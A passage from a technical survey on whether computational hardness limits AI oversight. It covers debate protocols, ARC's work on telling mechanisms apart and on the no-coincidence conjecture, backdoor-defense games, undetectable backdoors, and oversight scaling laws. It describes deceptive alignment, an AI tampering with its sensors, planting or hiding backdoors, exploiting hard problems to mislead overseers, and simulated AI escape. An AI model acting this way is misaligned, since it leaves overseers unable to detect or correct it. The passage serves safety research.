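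The first version of the theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities. The corrected version limits the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

Safety doesn't depend on stability. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward below

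$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η is a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation. If Alice's only correct arguments are unstable, she loses even when she is right. Long mathematical proofs are often like this, since one bad step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking those in Lean instead.

### What it takes to build Bob

Bob's strategy is a circuit with a number of gates proportional to at most

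$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where n is the length of the question in bits, and any gate may call Alice's strategy. The factor 2^(3q) arises because Bob assigns a probability to all 2^q combinations of answers. It is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so q has to stay small. The margin η also has to be small compared with Alice's reward. In the example where two of three subclaims are enough, ensuring that Alice is right 95% of the time gives a bound of around 10¹³ gates for each bit of the question, ignoring the constant factor. That is polynomial, but far too much to be practical. A smaller circuit might work, and nobody has shown how much of this cost is necessary.

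The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Each step finds a test, built from Alice's strategy, that can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, and adjusts his probabilities to pass it. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. But each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, which in general takes exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this procedure. Like Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, the theorem accounts for the computation needed to use the best strategy but not the computation needed to find it. A real training process would have to find Bob's strategy in some other way, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can.

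Suppose half the graphs in training contain a planted clique of 100 vertices and Alice always denies it. A good Bob gives every graph a 50% chance of containing one. Alice's average reward is then at most about half of what a prover who was always right could get with a stable argument, so the developers can see that training has failed. The protocol prevents Alice from gaining reward by exploiting the computational gap, but the developers still don't know which graphs contain cliques.

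Bob no longer has to locate errors, but he must learn to assign good probabilities in training, and Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument. The guarantee also assumes that Bob can call Alice's strategy, including anything she remembers about where she planted a clique, so it doesn't cover a separate model without that access.

### Correct verdicts that convey something else

These protocols all aim at a correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers how a debater can also influence the judge's other beliefs while arguing for that verdict. If the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, a debater could prove that it is while choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to assess.

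This was analysed in the 2023 protocol for variable human judgments. To reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact, Alice shifts all her reported probabilities up by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes and down by Δ if it is no. Bob and the judge work from samples, so they must tolerate small errors. With K = 1, a shift of up to about 0.0004 has almost no effect on Alice's chance of winning. But the information revealed over T steps grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the judge could work out the hidden fact, which takes on the order of six million steps at that size of shift.

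Giving Bob more computation wouldn't be enough to stop this, because the rules let him challenge only one step at a time, and no single report is wrong enough to make Alice lose. Holland and colleagues let him also challenge Alice's average error over the last W steps. This catches persistent shifts of about 1/(150√W) when K = 1, or 0.00007 for a window of 10,000 steps. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts her reports by this much or more wins less than 1% of the time. The judge, however, has to examine all W steps instead of one. This challenge also catches only persistent shifts in the same direction, so Alice could still influence the judge in other ways, such as by choosing which true evidence to present.

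## Can hardness hide a model's reasons from an overseer who reads its weights?

An overseer with a model's weights can rerun the computation behind an answer and inspect every step, but the steps may not reveal why the answer came out as it did. In 2022 Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, asked whether an efficient overseer can always find this out. Suppose a program outputs 1 on some inputs for one reason and on other inputs for a completely different reason. Christiano asked whether there is always a fast procedure that determines which reason applies to a given input.

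### Numbers that pass for primes

Christiano's example was the Fermat test, an old way to check whether a number n is prime. The test picks a random number a below n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. It is fast even when n has hundreds of digits. Every prime passes, and almost all other numbers fail for most choices of a. For example, 15 fails when a = 2, because dividing 2¹⁵ = 32,768 by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2.

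The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which aren't prime but pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. There are 43 of them below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. A number n passes for every a exactly when it has no repeated prime factor and, for each prime p that divides n, p − 1 divides n − 1. Every prime meets this condition because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

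Carmichael numbers are rare, but a search can select for them. Suppose an engineer wants a prime whose digits add up to 12. None exists, because every number with that digit sum is a multiple of 3. But a search that relies on the Fermat test will still return the Carmichael number 561.

Christiano worried that an AI could plan in the same way. One part of the system predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after each action, and another picks an action whose predicted readings look good. The readings may look good because people are safe or because the action tampers with the sensors. If tampering is easier than keeping people safe, a search for practical plans will favour it, much as the search for a digit sum of 12 favoured 561. ARC hoped to catch this by examining how the predictor reached its prediction, which requires an efficient way to tell the two mechanisms apart.

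For primes, such a method exists. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. The Miller–Rabin test keeps halving the exponent and finds that 2²⁸⁰ also leaves 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. So 67² leaves 1, which shows that 561 isn't prime, because for a prime n only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave 1. However, mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found the better tests in the 1970s, and nobody has an automatic way to derive the better tests from it. Training might likewise produce a predictor that works like the Fermat test without producing the refinement an overseer needs. An ideal overseer wouldn't need the refinement, since it could factor n.

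Christiano knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that lacked a known fast method for telling them apart. He still gave only about a 20% chance that some general principle that different mechanisms can be quickly distinguished is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. Such a principle would have to hold for every possible circuit, which is a very strong claim, and counterexamples are hard to recognise without an exact definition of "different mechanisms".

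If the principle is false, better interpretability tools won't solve the problem. The model might be unable to report whether an action would tamper with the sensors, so neither rewarding honest answers nor debate would help. One remaining option is to protect the sensors so well that tampering with them is harder than doing the task.

### Coincidences that need a reason

Eric Neyman stated a related question exactly, as a conjecture about circuits, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). The conjecture is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's argument that when an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect an explanation.

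The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and in a random shuffle each would break the rule with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance that none does is about

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^{n}}.$$

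With n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of breaking the rule, so the probability that none does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A random circuit behaves much like a random shuffle, so a circuit with property P presumably has some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has property P because it turns the n zeros at the end into ones.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* says that such structure always has a short description that a computer can check. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

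- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V is therefore allowed to make mistakes, but only on a small share of random circuits. Some mistakes are probably unavoidable. For example, some circuits leave their first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. For such a circuit, only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part matter, and the chance that all of them keep the rule is about 37%. V must accept the circuits that keep the rule, and because it may be unable to tell them from those that break it, it may have to accept both kinds.

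This tolerance makes the conjecture much weaker than one that required proof. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Every graph without a clique of a given size would then have a short proof that it has none, which most computer scientists doubt.

The verifier can't rely on testing the circuit on random inputs, either. When n = 100, a typical circuit violates property P on only about one in 10³⁰ of the relevant inputs, so random tests would almost never find a violation. ARC first considered the property that a circuit always outputs 1, but a few random inputs are enough to check that on typical circuits.

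There is little evidence for or against the computational no-coincidence conjecture. Neyman reports that when ARC experimented with small reversible circuits that had the property, the reason they had it was obvious from looking at them. But small circuits leave little room for a hidden reason. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so evidence against those versions would also count against the original. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it.

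Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that an explanation exists and is easy to check. An efficient overseer might still be unable to find it.

### The same question for neural networks

Aaronson describes a version for neural networks that take 2n bits and return n numbers, where an all-negative output stands for a catastrophe. A network with random weights will almost certainly produce an all-negative output on some input, and anyone who knows such an input can prove it. The conjecture is that if a network never produces an all-negative output, there is also short evidence of this, and that comparable evidence exists for at most 1% of random networks.

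The question makes sense only if random networks behave somewhat like random functions. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out when they do. The answer depends on the activation function σ, the nonlinear rule that each neuron applies to its input. Suppose two different inputs to the network produce uncorrelated signals at one layer. At the next layer, the correlation between their signals is

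$$\frac{\big(\mathbb E\,\sigma(z)\big)^2}{\mathbb E\big[\sigma(z)^2\big]},$$

where z is a standard Gaussian variable. For ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, this is 0.32. It rises to 0.49 and 0.60 over the next two layers and eventually approaches 1, so a deep ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input. With ten outputs, about 99.9% of such networks would avoid the all-negative output everywhere, and there would be no coincidence to explain.

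Dunbar and Aaronson show that the correlation decays to zero exactly when σ is nonlinear and its average over z is zero. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU and GELU do not. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its average zero, and a small correlation then shrinks by about 27% at each layer. The result relies on a standard approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with depth.

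The conjecture in their paper uses tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, which makes the property too common. If the outputs behave like independent random ones, about 37% of random networks have the property, so no verifier could accept all of them and reject 99% of random networks. The version in Aaronson's talk has 2n input bits, which avoids this problem.

In the paper, Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true, but Aaronson is sceptical in his talk. He suspects that a network with such an unlikely property may, by default, have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

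### A game between attacker and defender

An overseer may not need to explain a whole network if it can recognise the particular inputs on which something is wrong. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game about backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger and almost nowhere else. The game uses a class F of functions that give yes-or-no answers:

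1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw random examples of its behaviour, and must say which pair it has.

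Defense requires the trigger to be random. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original function that already treated that input as an exception, then backdoor it by moving the exception to another input. The two functions would look alike, so no defender could tell which was the original.

If the defender has unlimited computation, its chances depend on the *VC dimension* of F, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. This number also determines roughly how many examples it takes to learn a function from F. Up to a constant factor hidden in Θ, the defender's best guaranteed probability of winning is

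$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right).$$

The defender does this by drawing random examples of the function's behaviour, learning a new function from them, and checking whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. If the function class has a VC dimension of 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender can learn from batches of 200,000 examples. Each batch has at most a 20% chance of containing an altered input, and a majority vote over many batches makes the contaminated ones unimportant. The defender then wins about 98.5% of the time, but the learning method in the proof takes exponential time.

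If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defender can use the same strategy. But a class can be easy to defend even when it is impossible to learn efficiently. Christiano and colleagues construct an artificial example in which every program has access to a shared random function.

Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more checks deep. But the trigger for a backdoor that affects fewer than one input in a trillion nearly always has to be at such a leaf, because shallower leaves cover too many inputs. The defender can therefore run the tree just once and reject any input that needs 20 or more checks. This judges the input by how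 the tree reached its answer, which is what Christiano had hoped to do for sensor tampering.

Christiano and colleagues prove, however, that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than a coin flip against backdoors in general polynomial-size circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always win against the same backdoors, so under these assumptions the difficulty comes from limits on computation.

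Two other cryptographic results also suggest that hardness can limit oversight. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues argued that, under assumptions that include the hardness of planted clique, someone can plant a backdoor in certain kinds of model that no efficient overseer can detect from the weights. Aaronson cautions that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa have pointed out technical issues in the paper, which need further work to clarify. He also notes that an undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In 2025 Sarah Ball and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones.

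Christiano and colleagues study backdoors because they resemble *deceptive alignment*, in which a model cooperates while it sees signs that it is in training and misbehaves when those signs are missing. The comparison is imperfect because nobody picks a deceptive model's trigger at random. A defence that works by relearning the function might therefore fail, especially since a similar learning process produced the deception. But ordinary training is unlikely to produce the deliberate obfuscation in their proof, although a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. The overseer can also record the whole training process, and even their hard circuits would be easy to defend with the secret information the attacker used to build them.

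### Competing with random samples

Much of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) recent work is about estimating a model's average behaviour, such as the probability of a catastrophic output. The overseer could run the model on random inputs, but an event with probability 10⁻¹⁸ would take around 10¹⁸ runs to observe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains how knowing the model's structure could help. If a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with probability one in a million, the overseer can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the results.

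ARC's *matching sampling principle* holds that this kind of analysis never has to do worse than sampling. Let M be a network with weights θ whose input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. The principle says that every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant multiple of θ, such that G takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network and satisfies

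$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random runs, or 10,000 runs when ε = 0.01. If there were only one average to estimate, π could contain it. Using a huge number of contexts prevents this, because π is too short to contain all their answers.

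G must also be *mechanistic*, meaning that it estimates a program's behaviour without assuming that unexamined outputs resemble examined ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a program with 2ⁿ possible inputs predicts an average output of 0, but the program outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ unless π gives a reason to expect 1 on the other inputs too. This guards against models that behave well only on the inputs that overseers happen to test. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise conjecture.

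As stated, the principle must hold in the worst case, for every possible θ, including deliberately obfuscated weights. It handles these weights by allowing any explanation, even one that no efficient overseer could find. G also doesn't check the explanation, which would be dangerous if an untrusted model supplied it.

In the average-case form, G gets no explanation and only has to match sampling on average over random weights. For trained models, ARC proposes "train and explain", in which a second algorithm monitors the model and writes π during training. That algorithm may take at most a constant multiple of the training time, and G's error is averaged over contexts and the randomness in training.

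### Results for random networks

By 2025 ARC had average-case estimators for several problems, such as the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then beat sampling for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks with full connections between neighbouring layers. Their method, *cumulant propagation*, works as follows:

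1. Describe the distribution of the inputs by its cumulants. These are summary statistics that begin with means and covariances, and the later ones measure how far the distribution is from Gaussian.
2. Use the weights to calculate approximate cumulants for the next layer, up to some maximum order K.
3. Repeat this layer by layer, and report the estimated mean of the output.

For a network of width n, the squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that, at a fixed depth and for a small enough error ε, the method takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks of width 256. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times better than sampling, and with four they were 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the versions that tracked the most cumulants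 did worse than sampling.

The method also helps estimate how likely rare events are. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. That many random runs would usually include no such event.

So for random networks, an efficient overseer learns more by reading the weights than by using the same computation on queries. But these networks have no learned behaviour to explain, and the guarantee doesn't extend to trained ones. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters for which ARC would consider even matching sampling "a major research breakthrough".

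### Watching the training

Most cryptographers believe that obfuscation is possible, and the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) accepts that it would make analysis of finished weights hopeless in the worst case. ARC proposes instead to record structure as training adds it to the network, but its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

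Even a complete training record might be hard to use. Aaronson describes Neyman's question of whether a short digest could replace the full record. As a possible counterexample, he takes the training record to be a very long number x and the finished model to be the remainder when bˣ is divided by N, the product of two large primes. The overseer wants the remainder for cˣ, where c is some other base. A short digest of x would be enough to compute this for any c, but nobody knows how to produce one efficiently without the factors of N.

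Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he considers it very likely that explanations of neural networks exist, but more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the networks. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10%. Work on recognising when a model produces a good result by the wrong mechanism is mostly on hold, and nobody has yet stated that goal as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

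## When would an average-case lower bound bind a real overseer?

Even a proof of the planted clique conjecture would not show that any particular overseer must fail. The conjecture is about random graphs, polynomial-time algorithms and what happens as the number of vertices grows without limit. A real overseer has a fixed amount of computation, and the cases it judges have a fixed size and may not be random. An overseer that is right 90% of the time may also be good enough.

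### Small problems may have no gap

The two thresholds for planted clique, 2 log₂ n and √n, are both 16 at n = 256. In smaller graphs √n is lower, so if we ignore constant factors, the gap exists only above 256 vertices.

Constant factors can move this point a long way. One known algorithm finds cliques as small as 0.076√n in about n^4.2 steps. If those figures hold exactly, it would find every clique too large to occur by chance in graphs of up to about 130,000 vertices, taking roughly 3 × 10²¹ steps for the largest.

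In *Hard Optimization Problems have Soft Edges*, Marino and Kirkpatrick (2022) tested how much of the gap between the largest chance clique and √n simple searches can cover. In a graph with 10,000 vertices, that gap runs from about 21 members to 100. Their search starts from each vertex in turn and keeps adding the candidate with the most neighbours among the remaining candidates. It stops once it has a clique slightly too large to have arisen by chance, then uses that fragment to find the other members. This takes about n³ steps and found some planted cliques of only 40 vertices. Starting from connected pairs instead takes about n⁴ steps. That version succeeded on all five test graphs with cliques of 35, on two of five with cliques of 30, and on none with cliques of 25.

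These results don't contradict the conjecture, which allows fast algorithms to reach any fixed fraction of √n. In graphs of up to 40,000 vertices, the search kept succeeding at about the same fraction of √n, as expected if √n is the true computational threshold. But at 10,000 vertices, the search succeeded in most of the supposedly hard range.

Results about the limit can also make a problem look easier than it is in practice. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026. But according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss 2026), Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on formulas with more than 10^10000 variables. No one will encounter a formula that large, so the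 discovery makes 3-SAT easier only in the limit.

### How far a large budget reaches

The cost of an exhaustive search depends on how many cliques of any size the graph contains. The expected numbers for a random graph are:

| Vertices | Largest chance clique | √n | Cliques to search | Time at a billion billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 | 16 | 3 × 10⁷ | Under a second |
| 1,000 | 15 | 32 | 3 × 10¹¹ | Under a second |
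| 10,000 | 21 | 100 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 4 minutes |
| 100,000 | 27 | 316 | 2 × 10³² | 5 million years |
| 1,000,000 | 33 | 1,000 | 10⁴⁷ | More than 10²¹ years |

At 10,000 vertices, an overseer with enough hardware can search the whole gap, although a laptop checking a billion cliques per second would need about 7,000 years. At 100,000 vertices, no realistic amount of computing power is enough. Around 10,000 vertices, a thousand times more computing power only about doubles the size of graph the overseer can search. More computing power therefore helps if the overseer's cases stay roughly the same size, but not for long if they keep growing.

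### Random cases and chosen ones

The programs and plans that an overseer reviews don't come from the random distribution that an average-case bound assumes, and their regularities can make the overseer's task easier. For example, a new backdoor may resemble ones the overseer has seen before.

A bound also matters only to the extent that hard cases occur. Suppose that for 1% of submitted programs, no efficient overseer can do better than guessing. An overseer that judges all the others correctly is still right 99.5% of the time. But if the model under review chooses what to submit, it could make the hard cases much more common.

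Hard cases can look ordinary. To build their harder graphs, Nagda and Raghavendra start with ordinary planted ones, adjust the probabilities so that each graph becomes at most slightly more likely than before, and then add a little noise. Marino and Kirkpatrick tried a simpler disguise. Whenever they added an edge to complete the clique, they moved other edges so that every vertex kept its original number of neighbours. This did not affect their search when the clique was close to the natural size, so a disguise that defeats one method may not affect another.

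To apply the planted clique bound to code review, someone would need a reduction that quickly turns planted graphs into unsafe programs and random graphs into safe ones. These programs would also have to look like programs people want to run. Otherwise, the overseer could reject all of them and lose very little.

### Weak evidence from many cases

Many lower bounds rule out only near-certain detection. *Precise Error Rates for Computationally Efficient Testing* (Moitra and Wein, 2023) works out how accurate efficient tests can still be below the computational threshold. In its model, the solver sees a matrix that is either pure noise or noise plus a signal of strength λ along one hidden vector. If λ is above 1, the largest eigenvalue reveals the signal. Below 1 it doesn't, but if the hidden vector is sparse enough, exhaustive search can still detect the signal almost perfectly for some values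 of λ.

The best known fast test in that range adds up a function of all the eigenvalues. If it raises a false alarm on a fraction a of the pure-noise matrices, it detects a fraction

$$1-\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\sqrt{\tfrac12\log\tfrac{1}{1-\lambda^2}}\right)$$

of the signals, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. At λ = 0.9, a test with 5% false alarms detects 23% of the signals. If signals and pure noise are equally likely, the best cut-off gives the right verdict 68% of the time.

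That is poor evidence about a single case, but evidence from many cases can be combined. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a model routinely hides such signals, and it has 25 independent matrices that either all contain a signal or all don't. Adding the 25 scores gives the right answer about 99% of the time.

Other gaps leave much less signal. When a graph with a trillion vertices may contain a clique of 10,000, counting edges gives the right answer only 50.0014% of the time. Reaching 99% by combining independent graphs in this way would take about four billion graphs.

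The test's accuracy depends on λ but not on what kind of vector is hidden. If the hidden entries are randomly +1 or −1, no test of any kind does better below λ = 1. An accuracy of 68% could therefore mean that the overseer lacks computation or lacks information.

Moitra and Wein's claim that no fast test does better depends on a strengthened version of the low-degree conjecture. Ansh Nagda refuted their first version of that strengthened conjecture, and the replacement covers only this model and only functions whose outputs stay between fixed positive bounds.

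### Does hardness limit the AI as well?

An AI model is itself an efficient algorithm, so a problem too hard for every efficient overseer is also too hard for the model. This suggests that an overseer needn't worry about a model exploiting such problems.

But a model can benefit from something it doesn't understand, as in Christiano's example of an AI that tampers with its sensors without recognising the tampering.

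The argument also fails when the model created the problem, as when a debater plants a clique and then denies that it exists. Public-key cryptography relies on this asymmetry between whoever creates a problem and whoever has to solve it. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) constructs an encryption scheme from planted clique and an assumption about noisy linear equations. It uses a slightly stronger version of the conjecture than usual, in which algorithms fail even with about n^((log n)^α) steps, for some α between 0 and 1. That is more than polynomial but less than exhaustive search.

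Unequal computation can have the same effect. Marino and Kirkpatrick's searches failed to find a planted clique of 25 among 10,000 vertices. A model with enough hardware could find it in minutes by exhaustive search, but an overseer with a laptop could not. The hardness then limits only the overseer, unless the model names the vertices.

A model might also know a faster algorithm than its overseer does. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in deployed cryptography show how this could happen. The companies have restricted access to their findings. While such a method remains secret, a problem can be easy for those who know the method but seem impossible to everyone else.

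*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that an overseer controls the execution of the model it is checking, whereas classical proof systems treat the prover as an outside party. The overseer could therefore return the model to an earlier state, for example, and ask a different question. The model would have no memory of its first answer, so it couldn't adjust the second to match. This doesn't require a second, trustworthy model, which may not exist.

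### Limits that more computing can't remove

Some limits on oversight come from communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, who start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. They finish when, with high probability, their estimates for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that in some cases they must exchange at least on the order of

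$$M N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, however much computing power they have.

For ten agents, 1,000 objectives and a tolerance of 1%, the bound is about 660,000 bits, or less than 100 kilobytes, ignoring the constant factor. It becomes a serious obstacle only when the number of objectives or agents is enormous. Nayebi concludes that people should agree on a small set of objectives, and calls alignment "tractable in principle" if they do.

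A second, much more demanding bound replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where D is the number of possible states of the world and ν measures how much the agents' initial beliefs differ. A hundred independent yes-or-no facts give about 10³⁰ states, so agents whose beliefs differ noticeably could never finish. But this bound applies only if each bit of a message changes the odds by a limited factor and the agents first construct a shared starting belief in a particular way.

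Both bounds hold for the hardest beliefs and objectives, which may not be typical. They also require agreement on every objective, but an overseer may need only one verdict, such as whether to run a program.

Nayebi also argues that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable when there are many possible states. The argument rests partly on a proof that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling can need about 1/ν samples to notice a difference of size ν. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, that can take about a billion samples. This bound doesn't apply to an overseer that searches for dangerous events directly or estimates their probability from a model's weights. Nayebi likewise recommends focusing on the situations that matter most for safety.

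### Oversight across a 400-point gap

Theorems like these don't predict how often oversight fails with actual models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this by having language models play four games. In each, an overseer called the Guard tries to stop an opponent called Houdini. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles, as in chess, so that

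$$\Pr[\text{Guard wins}]=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}},$$

where E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is Houdini's.

They then fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability. For general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A gap of 400 points there means that people prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time. The lines give estimates of how often a trusted model could oversee one that is 400 points stronger, if it may work through a chain of intermediate models:

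| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help other players identify a secret opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge that guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

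These numbers don't measure computational hardness. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because they were more likely to write backdoors that worked. Among working backdoors, theirs were no harder for the Guard to detect. Engels and colleagues also say that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, so the Guards' failures on these can't be due to a computational gap.

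In the other three games, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. This is encouraging, but the success rates are extrapolated from fitted lines on the assumption that failures at different steps of the chain are independent. The Houdinis were also prompted to be deceptive, and a model that learned deception in training might behave differently.

### From hardness to "not solvable"

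Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, draws the much broader conclusion from hardness results that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment. Großmann cites proofs that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and that whether an action will cause harm is undecidable for sufficiently general systems, meaning no algorithm always gives the right answer, however long it runs. Großmann also cites the theorem that some language models have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can detect.

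Großmann acknowledges that the verification results are worst-case and that verification may still succeed for restricted systems, but considers the worst case the right standard for a general guarantee. That standard makes sense if one procedure has to certify every possible system. But a developer needs a guarantee only for the system it deploys, and it can choose to build one it knows how to check. Similarly, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement is provable, but Lean could still check a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

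Undecidability results also assume that a system has unlimited memory and running time. If a system must stop after a fixed number of steps and its inputs have a maximum length, it has only finitely many possible runs. An overseer with unlimited compute could check them all, so the remaining difficulty is how much computation checking takes. Worst-case theorems don't show how hard real systems are to check.

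Another of Großmann's arguments doesn't depend on complexity theory. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion uses, so an overseer that is right in nearly every case may still miss too many failures, even if every case is computationally easy.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) draws a narrower conclusion from another impossibility theorem. It measures a case's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every compliant case above some level of complexity, however much computing power is available. But the theorem doesn't rule out certificates for individual cases, and the paper recommends building systems that supply them. If the verifier is sound and the policy is the right one, an overseer can avoid approving anything unsafe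 by rejecting whatever it can't certify, though it will also reject some safe systems.
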